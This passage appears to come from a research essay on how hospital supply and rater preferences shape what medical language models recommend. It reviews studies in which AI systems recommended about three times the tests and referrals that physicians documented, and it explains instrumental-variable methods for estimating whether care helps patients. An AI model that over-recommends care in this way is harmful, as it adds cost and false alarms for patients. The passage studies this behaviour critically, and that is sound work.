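A large language model learns mostly from text rather than from tables of ages, blood results and orders. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, then adjust it to give answers that people rate more highly. Supply can influence what the model learns at either stage, even if no text mentions how many beds were free.

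### How supply reaches a language model

Clinical notes are the most direct way for the local supply of doctors to influence a model's recommendations. Where cardiologists are plentiful, doctors tend to schedule more frequent visits, and their notes usually don't mention how many cardiologists there are. Supply can also influence the model through a doctor's question, because a draft plan that a doctor asks it to check already reflects local habit.

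Guidelines and textbooks can correct habit where their authors had good trials to use. Elsewhere, the authors rely on experience, which may reflect how many beds their hospitals had. There is almost no guidance on some decisions, such as when to hospitalise a patient with heart failure, so a model has little to learn from except usual practice. Payment may affect guidance too. Choosing Wisely, a campaign that began in the United States in 2012, publishes medical societies' lists of tests and treatments to avoid. Most of the services on the American lists were cheap or made no difference to the income of the society that listed them.

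Medical writing also describes tests more often than decisions not to test. A textbook chapter on tiredness lists the tests that can reveal each cause, but a doctor's note about a tired patient rarely mentions the tests the doctor decided against. A model trained on this writing could therefore learn to order more tests than doctors do.

Physicians' ratings could add to this. Suppose physicians compare pairs of care plans that differ only in whether they include a thyroid test, and prefer the plan with the test 73% of the time. By the formula that turned admission rates into rewards, the test is worth 1 unit of reward, so training on that reward makes the model more likely to recommend it. The physicians may prefer the test only because it is routine where they work, and they don't pay for it or deal with a false alarm.

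### Care plans for 200 visits

In October 2026, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* on the cost of the care that language models recommend. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), they gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States. Each system read what the patient had presented with and wrote a care plan. The researchers compared each plan with the one the treating physician had documented, pricing every test and referral at Medicare's 2026 rates.

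The 20 general-purpose models recommended care worth an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) gives a range of $209 to $599 across the models. Tests accounted for $176 of the models' average and $71 of the physicians'. Referrals to specialists made up the rest, about $138 and $26. The models also recommended nearly twice as many new medicines as the physicians, but the researchers did not price these. Systems built specifically for medicine did not recommend less care than the general-purpose models.

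Physicians ordered no tests in 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%). Depending on the system, the AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits. They most often added standard blood tests: a blood count, a general chemistry panel, cholesterol, thyroid hormone and a measure of long-term blood sugar.

The researchers also tried prompts that asked the models to be careful with money. *Neural Networks Recommend More Tests Than Doctors* (Hi-News.ru, 2026, in Russian) reports that under the most frugal prompt, the recommended care still cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians'. That would be about $136 per visit, so the prompt removed roughly four-fifths of the excess over the physicians' cost.

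Some of the extra care was justified. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out. This is a share of plans, not of added tests, so it could include plans with one useful addition and several useless ones.

The comparison measures how far the models depart from usual practice, not from need. Some physicians may have tested too little, and some may have left a test out of the note because they had ordered it earlier. The researchers also extracted the orders from both sets of plans using other language models, which may have counted a suggestion to "consider" a test as an order. But such errors would have to be very large to explain a threefold difference, and they would not explain why a request to save money removed most of the difference.

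### Tests that doctors advise against

A second study from the same month, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, had much more favourable results. Dean Ariel of Clalit, an Israeli health service, Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University and colleagues tested whether six commercial models recommend doing nothing when that is the right choice. *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) describes the design. The researchers wrote 225 clinical scenarios based on 15 Choosing Wisely recommendations. In some, the patient needed no test or treatment. In parallel versions, the researchers added details that made one necessary, so they could detect both unnecessary care and wrongly withheld care.

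The models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases and advised against necessary care in 0.6%. A model that always advised against care would have failed the cases where care was necessary, so the models were using the details of each case.

The errors clustered in a few topics. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the models recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses. For small thyroid nodules that doctors had found by chance, they recommended an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8%. If all 15 topics counted equally, these two would account for almost nine-tenths of the errors, and the average for the other 13 would be below 1%. Medical opinion is divided on both topics. Ariel concludes that the models learned restraint from the medical literature but also learned doctors' "less disciplined habits".

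The models also disagreed with one another. Laban warned that on identical cases, the rate of unnecessary recommendations could range from below 10% to 80% depending on the chatbot. Developers presumably trained the models on much of the same medical literature, so the later stages of training probably affect this rate considerably.

### Why the two studies disagree

The *Annals* scenarios each turned on a particular test or treatment, whereas the *NEJM AI* models had to write a whole plan. A small error rate per test can produce a large error rate per plan. Suppose a model considers 15 tests that a patient doesn't need, and recommends each of them 5.4% of the time, independently. The chance that its plan contains at least one is:

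1 − (1 − 0.054)^15 = 57%

This falls within the 45% to 79% range that Aran and colleagues found in visits where the physicians had ordered no tests. The match may be a coincidence, because real error rates differ between tests and blood tests are often ordered together. But the calculation shows that a model could behave the same way in both studies and still perform well in one and badly in the other.

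The studies also used different standards. Ariel and colleagues counted a recommendation as unnecessary only if a medical society had advised against it in such a case. Aran and colleagues compared total costs, so a thyroid test that a physician had not ordered added to the difference even if it would have helped. Choosing Wisely's advice has been public for years and probably appears many times in the models' training data. Their answers to the scenarios may therefore reflect a well-known rule, but no such rule covers most combinations of complaints in an ordinary visit.

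Finally, a written scenario can contain everything needed to reach the right answer, while a real note may leave out why the doctor thought no test was necessary.

For supply-driven care, the choice of topics matters most. Medical societies can list a test as unnecessary only once they have reached a view on it. The *Annals* result is therefore good evidence that models can apply published advice against low-value care, but much weaker evidence about supply-sensitive care, for which little advice exists. The extra referrals in the *NEJM AI* study, worth about $111 per visit, are closer to supply-sensitive decisions.

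### Harm from adding care and from leaving it out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, to measure how much a model's advice could hurt a patient. Higher bills and broken rules don't measure this. The benchmark uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Each case has a list of possible actions, 4,249 in all, and specialists rated whether the benefit of each action outweighed its harm. A model makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action, and an error of omission if it leaves out a necessary one.

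Among 31 language models and related systems, the worst made at least one severely harmful error in 22.2% of cases. Most severe errors (76.6%) were omissions, though omissions made up about half of all harmful errors. A hypothetical doctor who only offered reassurance would have made a severe error in about 29% of cases, more than any of the models.

The benchmark includes a measure of excess called restraint. Among the recommended actions that specialists rated as either appropriate or uncertain, it is the share they rated as appropriate:

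restraint = appropriate actions / (appropriate actions + uncertain actions)

If a model recommends six appropriate actions and four whose benefit is doubtful, its restraint is 60%. The models' restraint scores ranged from 44.6% to 69.3%. The model with the highest restraint, OpenAI's o3-mini, was also the least complete, recommending every important action in only 28.2% of cases. Across 176 models and combinations of models, restraint and completeness had a correlation of −0.69. The safest of these had intermediate restraint.

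Wu and colleagues also gave 30 of the cases to ten internal medicine physicians, who worked without AI. The average model's plans were more complete than the physicians' and no less restrained. This seems to contradict the *NEJM AI* study, but the patients were different. A doctor had already found each NOHARM case difficult enough to ask a specialist about, whereas most of the *NEJM AI* patients had left their visit without any tests. The NOHARM raters also weighed benefit against harm, not price, so a cheap blood test with a slight benefit could count as appropriate.

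The models in that version date from 2025 or earlier. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports results from a later version, in which potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT 5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick was among the five models with the lowest rates of such cases in the 2025 version, so a model's position evidently depends heavily on the version of the benchmark.

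Specialists' ratings can also reflect supply-driven habits. The NOHARM raters agreed closely on which actions were appropriate, but they may have shared some of these habits. If they all considered frequent follow-up visits beneficial, the benchmark would penalise a model for not recommending one.

### Why do models recommend too much?

Learned practice explains the pattern of errors in the *Annals* study well, since the models did worst where doctors also disagree. It explains the *NEJM AI* results less well. If the models had copied how often doctors order tests, their plans would have cost about as much as the doctors' plans. Choosing the most common decision would not have raised the cost either, because in most visits that decision was to order nothing. Learned practice can explain the higher cost only if the models learned from writing that mentions more tests than doctors normally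 order, as textbooks and published cases probably do.

Aran and colleagues write that the models' advice resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from being sued. Language models don't fear lawsuits, but their developers do not want to be blamed for a missed cancer, and people who rate answers may prefer cautious ones. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found related behaviour when they compared models' advice with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that assesses screening and other preventive care. The models departed from the recommendations mainly because they avoided definite statements. Newer models agreed with the panel much more often. A model can avoid a definite "no" by listing possible tests, although this is not the same as ordering one.

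Missing context must also contribute. The physicians had examined their patients, while the models had only the notes. A doctor advising from a note alone might also ask for more tests. In a liver cancer study described in The ASCO Post, a cancer news publication, doctors departed from guidelines when a patient's liver was too weak for one treatment or strong enough for another, and the researchers suggested that language models may miss such context. But the models here had the same notes under every prompt, so missing context alone cannot explain the large share of the excess that disappeared when they were asked to save money.

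The remaining explanation is that ordering a test creates no further work for a model, whereas a doctor has to explain the test, read the result and deal with any false alarm. This explanation has the most direct evidence, because researchers have changed the penalty for ordering a test and measured the effect. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that chooses tests before making a diagnosis. In training, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the reward whenever the model ordered a complete blood count, and between 0 and 1 for other tests. The model then ordered the blood count in 2.5% of cases instead of 19.2%. Its accuracy score also fell slightly, from 84.1 to 81.9, because some of the blood counts had been useful.

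The same danger applies to the frugal prompts. They made the plans cheaper, but the cost figures cannot show whether the models dropped useless tests or necessary ones. The trade-off between restraint and completeness in NOHARM is some reason to worry that they dropped necessary ones.

Greater accuracy doesn't always require more testing, however. *MedAction* (2026) compares three models on 100 difficult diagnostic cases at Medicare prices. OpenAI's o3-mini ordered tests worth $1,162 per case and reached the right diagnosis in 62% of cases. A smaller model that the researchers trained to choose tests step by step spent $1,011 per case and was right in 70%. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies in which language models chose tests more cost-consciously than physicians. Results from difficult cases may not apply to routine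 visits, though. When a diagnosis is hard, almost any doctor orders tests and a model can save money by choosing better ones, but in a routine visit the main question is often whether to test at all.

### Changing the supply and keeping the patient the same

A model might recommend excessive care for reasons unrelated to capacity or payment. For example, it might waste money by ordering the same blood tests for everyone. To find out whether supply affects a model's recommendations, researchers would have to change the supply and keep the patient the same. None of these studies varied the number of free beds, the patient's insurance or the doctor's pay in the prompt. The frugal prompts come closest, but they told the models how to behave instead of describing a hospital's circumstances.

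Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a test by Isaac Kohane, who also worked on the Boston study of laboratory tests. Kohane chose 200 pairs of simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair should have priority, and compared his decisions with those of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. This test can show whom a model would put first when care is scarce, but not whether it would recommend more care when beds are plentiful. Kohane warns that AI tools could end up serving insurers and administrators instead of patients.

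Researchers could test this directly at little cost. They could repeatedly give a model a note about a woman with worsening heart failure, varying whether the ward is full or has ten free beds, and whether the hospital earns a fee for each admission or receives a fixed budget. The model could reasonably recommend admission less often when the ward is full, but if it recommended admission more often when the hospital earned a fee for it, the extra recommendations would be supply-driven.

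A model that ignored all these details could still give supply-driven advice. It might recommend a cardiology visit every three months, regardless of the local capacity described in the prompt, because most of the notes it learned from came from places with enough cardiologists to offer visits that often.

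## How can benefit be estimated from records of supply-driven decisions?

To find out whether a cardiology visit helps, researchers have to compare similar patients who received different amounts of care, because how often doctors schedule visits doesn't show whether they do any good. Supply often creates such comparisons by accident. Suppose a woman with heart failure is admitted to hospital only because a bed is free. A model trained to copy her doctor learns to recommend admission for women like her. An analyst can instead compare her outcome with that of an equally ill woman who arrived when the hospital was full and went home. As long as the number of free beds is unrelated to how ill the patients are, the variation in supply that biases the model also helps the analyst estimate the effect of admission.

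### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable, such as the ambulance company in Doyle and colleagues' study, influences the decision and affects the outcome only through that decision. Newhouse and McClellan (1998) describe using such variables to estimate a treatment's effect when nobody has run a trial or could run one.

At the invented hospitals A and B, admission lowers a high-need patient's risk of death by four percentage points and does nothing for a low-need patient. Now suppose that ambulances take patients to A and B by rota, whatever their condition. Both hospitals then receive the same mix of patients, like the two groups in a randomised trial. A admits 72% of them and B admits 44%. A's death rate is 0.16 points lower, because its extra admissions include some high-need patients. The analyst divides the difference in deaths by the difference in admissions:

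benefit per added admission = (death rate at B − death rate at A) / (admission rate at A − admission rate at B)

= 0.16 points / 0.28 = 0.57 points

Each added admission lowers a patient's risk of death by 0.57 points on average. This estimate relies on four assumptions. First, the choice of hospital must change how many patients doctors admit, which the analyst can check in the records. Second, the rota must send equally ill patients to both hospitals, which the analyst can check only for recorded characteristics. Third, the hospital must affect survival only through admission. If A also had better emergency doctors, the estimate would wrongly include the lives they saved in the benefit of admission. Fourth, A must admit everyone whom B would have admitted, which is called monotonicity. Otherwise, some patients would be refused a bed because they went to A, and the estimate would mix their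 losses with other patients' gains.

If the records show each patient's need, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each level:

| Patients | Admitted at A | Admitted at B | Difference in death rate | Benefit per added admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 44% | 0.16 points | 0.57 points |
| High need | 90% | 80% | 0.40 points | 4 points |
| Low need | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The separate answers are exactly right, and they are what a hospital would want to know. The overall figure is low because only 40 of the 280 extra patients A admits per 1,000 are high-need.

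The split is possible only if the record shows need. If doctors recognise need from a patient's colour or breathing but don't record it, the analyst has only a single estimate of 0.57 points for everyone. A manager who thought this too small to justify a bed might cut A's admissions to B's level, which would prevent 240 useless admissions and 40 useful ones.

Estimating benefit with instrumental variables also takes a lot of data. If about 5% of patients die, the analyst would need roughly 290,000 patients at each hospital for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in mortality of 0.16 percentage points. In a trial that admitted a random half of all patients, the difference to detect would be 1.6 points, and the analyst would need about 2,900 patients in each half.

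### Marginal patients

If A admits everyone whom B would admit, 44% of patients get a bed at either hospital and 28% get one at neither. The rota affects the treatment of only the remaining 28%, the marginal patients, so the 0.57-point figure applies only to them. The average admission lowers the risk of death by more, 2 points at A and 2.9 at B, because the averages include the patients who most obviously need a bed. The marginal figure therefore greatly understates the benefit of admissions as a whole, and the averages would overstate the benefit of building more beds.

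*Analysis of Benefit of Intensive Care Unit Transfer for Deteriorating Ward Patients* (Grieve, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019) applied this reasoning to intensive care transfers. Doctors at 49 British hospitals had assessed 13,011 patients who were getting worse on ordinary wards, and had moved 38% of them to intensive care. The researchers paired similar patients, one assessed when many intensive care beds were available (typically seven) and one when few were (typically two). Doctors transferred 43% of the patients assessed when many beds were available and 33% of those assessed when few were.

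Before adjustment, the death rate within 28 days was 13.1 percentage points higher among the paired patients who were transferred to intensive care than among those who were not. Adjusting for age, recorded severity and other factors reduced the difference to 7.4 points. With bed availability as the instrumental variable, transfer was estimated to lower the death rate by 4.9 points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 26.4 points to an increase of 16.6, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or considerable harm.

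Grieve and colleagues wanted to estimate the benefit for more than one set of marginal patients. When two beds are free, a doctor may leave a patient on the ward but would transfer him if there were a third. When five are free, the patient whose transfer depends on one more bed seems less ill. The marginal patients therefore differ with the number of free beds. The decisions also contain clues about what the records omit. If a doctor transfers someone with mild recorded symptoms when beds are scarce, the doctor was probably worried about something unrecorded, such as frailty. The researchers estimated this hidden part of each decision and used it to predict how each patient would have fared with and without transfer.

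The predicted benefit grew with severity. On a severity scale from 0 to 20, transfer raised the estimated death rate by 3.7 points for patients who scored 0 and lowered it by 25.4 points for those who scored 19. It lowered the estimated rate by 10.1 points among patients whom doctors had transferred and raised it by 3.3 points among those they had left on the ward. We would expect this pattern if doctors mostly choose the right patients, but nearly all of these estimates have intervals that include zero. They also depend on a statistical model of how doctors decide, which the simple ratio doesn't require.

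### Distance to hospital

Where people live can also serve as an instrumental variable, because they rarely choose a home with heart attacks in mind. McClellan, McNeil and Newhouse (1994) studied older Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1991. For each patient, they compared the distances to types of hospital that treated heart attacks more or less intensively. Patients who lived relatively close to an intensive hospital were more likely to have invasive procedures, but seemed about as healthy as the rest.

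Greater use of the procedures was associated with mortality at most five percentage points lower over one to four years. All of this gain appeared on the first day in hospital, so McClellan and colleagues attributed it to other treatments. Hospitals equipped for invasive procedures apparently also gave better emergency care. Distance therefore affected survival through something other than the procedures, which violates the third assumption. The researchers could detect this only because they knew when patients died. They concluded that the procedures themselves did very little for marginal patients.

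*The Lifetime Costs and Benefits of Medical Technology* (Cutler, 2007) used the same instrumental variable with 17 years of follow-up and reached a more favourable result. Revascularisation (reopening or bypassing blocked arteries) was associated with more than one extra year of life expectancy. Some benefits may take longer than four years to appear. But if nearby intensive hospitals also gave better care on the first day, part of the extra year is due to that care, and longer follow-up can't separate its effect from that of revascularisation.

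Distance can also be related to other factors that affect mortality. McClellan and colleagues found that early mortality was 0.6 percentage points higher among heart attack patients in rural areas, even after allowing for their poorer access to intensive treatment. An analyst who ignored this difference would attribute all of the higher rural mortality to a lack of procedures.

### Differences between doctors

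When chance decides which doctor a patient sees, the doctor can serve as the instrumental variable. Economists developed this approach in studies of courts, where some judges are more lenient than others and defendants can't choose their judge. In medicine, the analyst compares the patients of doctors who often admit, test or operate with the patients of doctors who rarely do.

The design assumes that doctors differ only in how readily they treat. If they also differ in skill, the estimated benefit can have the wrong sign. Suppose two doctors at one hospital are each randomly assigned 100 patients, 40 of whom have high need. The benefit of admission is the same as at A and B.

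| Doctor | High-need patients admitted (of 40) | Low-need patients admitted (of 60) | All admitted | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 38 | 6 | 44% | 1.52 |
| Unskilled | 32 | 40 | 72% | 1.28 |

The unskilled doctor admits 28 more patients but prevents 0.24 fewer deaths. The ratio implies that each added admission raises the risk of death by 0.86 points, although admission harms nobody in this example. The unskilled doctor admits extra patients who gain nothing and sends home some high-need patients whom the skilled doctor would admit, which violates monotonicity. Splitting the patients by need would again give the right answers of 4 points and zero, but doctors differ in skill mainly because some notice things that are not in the records.

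A 2022 study by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found this problem among radiologists who check chest X-rays for pneumonia. Patients with possible pneumonia were randomly assigned to radiologists, and those whose pneumonia was missed were likely to come back to hospital, so the researchers could estimate how many cases each radiologist had missed. Currie and colleagues report that the radiologists varied a great deal in skill and somewhat in their threshold for diagnosing pneumonia. According to Mullainathan and Obermeyer, the less skilled ones also tended to diagnose it more often, as in the invented example. This can be sensible, because a radiologist who knows that the signs are hard to read may prefer a false alarm to a missed case.

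If researchers can measure both kinds of error, they can separate skill from threshold. In the model that Currie and colleagues use, a doctor's skill γ is:

γ = [Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)] / 2

TPR is the share of patients needing treatment who get it, and FPR is the share of patients not needing treatment who get it. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. The skilled doctor in the example has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, which give a γ of about 1.5. The unskilled doctor has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 67%, which give a γ of about 0.2. But for hospital admissions, usually nobody finds out which of the admitted patients would have been fine at home.

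Analysts can also look for signs that monotonicity has failed. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) notes that the assumption requires every decision-maker to be equally skilled, and proposes a statistical test of the design. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a practical guide, explains that under monotonicity two doctors who treat equally often would make identical decisions, so their patients should have equal average outcomes. It also recommends checking that the doctors who treat most overall do so in every subgroup, such as the young and the old. It warns that one common test will probably detect only gross violations. The estimate is still a sensible average of patients' benefits under a weaker assumption, but the two doctors in the example would violate that assumption too, because with only two decision-makers it is the same as monotonicity.

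### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer combined machine learning with a design of this kind in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They examined 246,265 emergency department visits at a leading American teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors sent 2.9% of patients for a definitive test for a blocked heart artery, either catheterisation or a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works hard. Of the tested patients, 14.6% later had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

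They trained a model to predict this result from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, including past illnesses, laboratory results and the main symptom. Then they applied it to patients who were not in the training data. The model only identified groups in which doctors might be making mistakes. The researchers looked at what happened to the patients to decide whether the doctors were making mistakes.

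At a limit of $150,000 per year of life saved, 62% of the tests were not worth doing. The average cost was $89,714, so someone who looked only at the average would have judged testing worthwhile. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1.1% had a positive result, and testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved. Among the fifth with the highest risk, 42.9% had a positive result, and the cost was $46,017. Some of the stents may have been unnecessary, but that would make the tests look more useful than they were, so it can't explain why so many looked wasteful.

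Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest range of predicted risk. This alone doesn't show a mistake, since the doctors had information the model lacked. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied that testing the remaining high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 more positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors actually found in the same data. When the researchers added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for every untested patient with the highest risk, so doctors were evidently using the ECG well.

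Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore tracked deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late among untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event exceeds 2%. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, so doctors were right not to test most of them. But in the highest of ten risk ranges, which held 0.15% of the untested patients, the rate was 15.6%.

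Doctors might have recognised the danger but decided against a test because the patient was too frail for surgery or a stent. They would normally still have ordered an ECG and a troponin test, a cheap blood test for heart damage, because both also guide drug treatment. Among high-risk patients, the event rate was 4.3% for those who had no ECG and 6.6% for those who had no troponin test, so frailty doesn't explain all the missed cases.

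**Differences between shifts.** For more direct evidence, the researchers used the changing teams of nurses who assess patients on arrival. A nurse who notices that a patient is sweating and tells the doctor may prompt a test. Some teams' patients were therefore tested more often, and a patient's team depended on the time of arrival. The instrumental variable was the share of the shift's other patients who had a test, and the researchers compared shifts at the same hour and on the same day of the week. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and heart disease risk factors. Their predicted risk differed slightly, by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation for a typical difference in testing between shifts.

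On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts fared no better. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, mortality over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of roughly a third. If some nursing teams had given better care overall, lower-risk patients should have benefited too, but they did not.

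The direction of this effect is easier to believe than its size. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients in the quarter of shifts with the most testing, and 5.8% in the quarter with the least. If the mortality estimate reflects a gap of that size, each extra test lowered the risk of death by 9 to 10 percentage points, although only 7.7% of the group died within the year. The gap between the most extreme shifts may have been larger, or the patients whose testing depended on the shift may have been unusually ill. The estimate is also imprecise, so chance may have inflated it. The evidence of under-testing is convincing mainly because the shift comparison agrees with the outcomes of the untested patients.

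The researchers also found both kinds of error in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients nationwide. These records had no ECG or troponin results, so they are weaker evidence that doctors had overlooked the untested patients.

### Why incentives alone don't explain both errors

Payment can easily explain over-testing. If a test is always accurate, a doctor in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model orders it when:

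h > (c − ν) / g

Here h is the doctor's estimate of the chance of a blockage, c is the cost of the test, g is the net gain from treating a blockage, and ν is what the doctor gains from ordering the test. Suppose c is 1 and g is 10. If ν is 0, the doctor tests everyone whose risk is above 10%. If ν is 0.5, the threshold falls to 5%. The extra tests, on people with risks between 5% and 10%, are wasteful, but a doctor who judges risk correctly still tests everyone above 10%. A shortage of test slots raises the threshold above 10%, so nobody below 10% is tested and some people above it miss a useful test.

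Payment and shortage could together produce both overtesting and undertesting if doctors tested too many patients on quiet days and too few on busy ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked for this and found that a patient's chance of a test did not depend on how many tests the hospital had done 12 to 28 hours earlier. They also found that doctors on low-testing shifts tested 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients and 82% fewer of the highest-risk ones than doctors on the highest-testing shifts. If doctors had simply raised their threshold for testing, the drop should have been much larger among the lowest-risk patients.

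The remaining explanation is that doctors misjudge risk, so h is too high for some patients and too low for others. The formula that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Doctors seemed to use a few important facts fairly well and neglect many less important ones, such as past laboratory results. They also gave too much weight to chest pain. At the same predicted risk, patients who complained of it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested.

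More experienced doctors tested fewer low-risk patients and more high-risk ones, so comparing doctors by how often they tested would have run into the problem with skill described above.

Supply may still influence testing, since incentives may account for part of the over-testing. But correcting for supply would not be enough to turn doctors' decisions into a good guide to need. In the researchers' simulation of efficient testing, the number of tests falls by 47%, yet 29% of the tests that are done go to patients whom doctors currently don't test.

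### When crowding harms patients directly

Free beds are an appealing instrumental variable because hospitals count them every day, but a full ward can harm patients in ways other than keeping them out. In the study of newborns, dividing the difference in deaths by the difference in admissions would have produced an impossible estimate of intensive care's benefit for the smallest babies.

Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, which used the British patients whom Grieve and colleagues later studied. They asked whether admitting a deteriorating patient to intensive care within four hours helps. When at least two beds were empty, doctors admitted 21.2% of patients that quickly, and 30.0% of all patients died within 90 days. When no beds were empty, the figures were 8.8% and 31.6%. Dividing the difference in deaths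 by the difference in prompt admissions (1.6 / 0.124) gives an estimated benefit of about 13 percentage points from prompt admission. After adjustment for severity, age and time of day, the estimate was 7.4 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

For patients whom the assessing clinician had recommended for intensive care, the estimated benefit was 16.2 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 31.3. However, the unadjusted figures for this group don't follow a clear pattern. Mortality was 35.0% with two or more beds free, 41.8% with one and 35.9% with none. If the shortage were harmful, mortality should have been highest when no beds were free.

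Harris and colleagues argue that crowding inside the intensive care unit can't have harmed the two-thirds of patients who never entered it. They also found that patients assessed when no bed was free deteriorated more before admission, which suggests that the delay itself harmed them. This is a good answer to concerns about crowding in the unit, but not in the rest of the hospital. Intensive care may be full because many inpatients are very ill, and then nurses on the ordinary wards are probably stretched too.

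A shortage of beds delayed admission and also reduced the share of patients who entered intensive care at any time in the following week, from 38% to 25%. The estimate for prompt admission therefore includes the benefit of being admitted at all.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When an assumption is doubtful, an analyst can still work out how much the conclusion depends on it. A sensitivity analysis assumes a violation of a certain size and recalculates the result. Suppose that crowding on the ordinary wards raises mortality by δ points when intensive care is full, whether or not doctors admit the patient promptly. The simple ratio from the British data becomes:

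benefit of prompt admission = (1.6 − δ) / 0.124

If δ is 1, the estimated benefit drops from 13 points to about 5. If δ is 1.6, the estimated benefit is zero, and any larger value would imply that prompt admission is harmful. The analyst can't determine δ from the records, but doctors and nurses may be able to judge whether 1.6 extra deaths per 100 patients is plausible. The shortage of beds changed only 12.4% of decisions, so the division magnifies every error about eightfold. An instrumental variable that barely changes treatment is therefore risky even in a very large dataset, where the confidence interval may be narrow.

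The same approach works for comparisons without an instrumental variable. In Grieve and colleagues' adjusted comparison, the death rate was 7.4 points higher among transferred patients. If transfer had no effect, those patients must have been sicker in unrecorded ways that added 7.4 points to their risk. That is conceivable, since doctors move the patients who worry them most.

Bounds give the lowest and highest effects that fit the records and the analyst's assumptions. They are useful for patients whose treatment the instrumental variable doesn't affect. For example, the analyst may want to know how the death rate at hospitals A and B would change if doctors admitted everyone instead of no one. Suppose high-need patients have a 10% risk of death without admission and 6% with it, while low-need patients have a 1% risk either way. The true effect is a reduction of 1.6 percentage points. But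 the records don't show how discharged patients would have fared in hospital, or how admitted patients would have fared at home. If the analyst assumes only that anywhere from none to all of them would have died, admitting everyone could lower the death rate by as much as 43 points or raise it by as much as 29.

Medical knowledge can narrow this range. If doctors are confident that no group of these patients would have an average risk above 10%, with or without admission, the effect must lie between a reduction of 3.2 points and an increase of 4.0. We still can't tell from the records and the rota whether admitting everyone would help on average, although we can estimate the effect precisely for marginal patients.

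Mullainathan and Obermeyer's estimate of how many tests were missing also depends heavily on its assumptions. They imagined moving high-risk patients to the shifts that tested most. If only the highest-risk fifth benefit, because only they had clearly lower mortality on those shifts, this would increase testing by 15.6%. If untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same predicted risk, the figure rises to 99.5%. Neither calculation covers patients whom no shift would have tested, because comparing shifts provides no evidence about them. Even at the lower figure, a hospital that cut testing for everyone would lose some tests that save lives.

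## How can a model be trained towards benefit rather than usual practice?

A developer has to turn an estimate of benefit into a policy before it can serve as advice about a patient, and for most medical decisions nobody has a good estimate to start from. Some remedies therefore still train the model on doctors' decisions, but are more selective about which ones they use.

### Choosing better teachers

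A developer could train the model only on records from doctors whose patients do well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with records from a university hospital between 2010 and 2013. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the expected number. They classed 397 clinicians as low-mortality and 110 as high-mortality. They trained separate recommenders on the patients of low-mortality clinicians, high-mortality clinicians and all clinicians, and had each produce lists of orders for six common reasons for admission, such as pneumonia and chest pain.

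Learning from all clinicians worked better than learning only from those with low patient mortality. When the researchers compared the lists with clinical guidelines, those learned from all clinicians had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the low-mortality group and 0.65 to 0.77 for the hospital's own order sets. The ranking was the same when they compared the lists with what doctors had ordered for patients who did better than expected (average AUCs of 0.91, 0.87 and 0.78).

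Some of this gap may come from the amount of data, since the recommender based on all clinicians learned from 5,230 patients and the one based on low-mortality clinicians learned from 1,046. The study therefore shows that discarding most of the records can make a recommender worse overall, but it doesn't rule out that the low-mortality clinicians practised better.

Death rates are also a noisy way to choose which clinicians a model should learn from. If an average clinician treats 50 patients who each have a 5% risk of death, there is an 8% chance that none of them will die. All the clinicians worked at one hospital, so choosing among them could not remove the influence of its bed supply or how it was paid.

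Choosing which hospital's decisions to train on could make matters worse. In the invented example, hospital A's doctors prevent more deaths than hospital B's, so a developer who looked only at survival would choose A, and the model would learn to admit 60% of low-need patients. Those useless admissions don't raise the death rate, so they wouldn't count against A. If the developer also counted the cost of beds, B might look better, but its doctors send home a fifth of the patients who need admission.

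### Learning where experts agree

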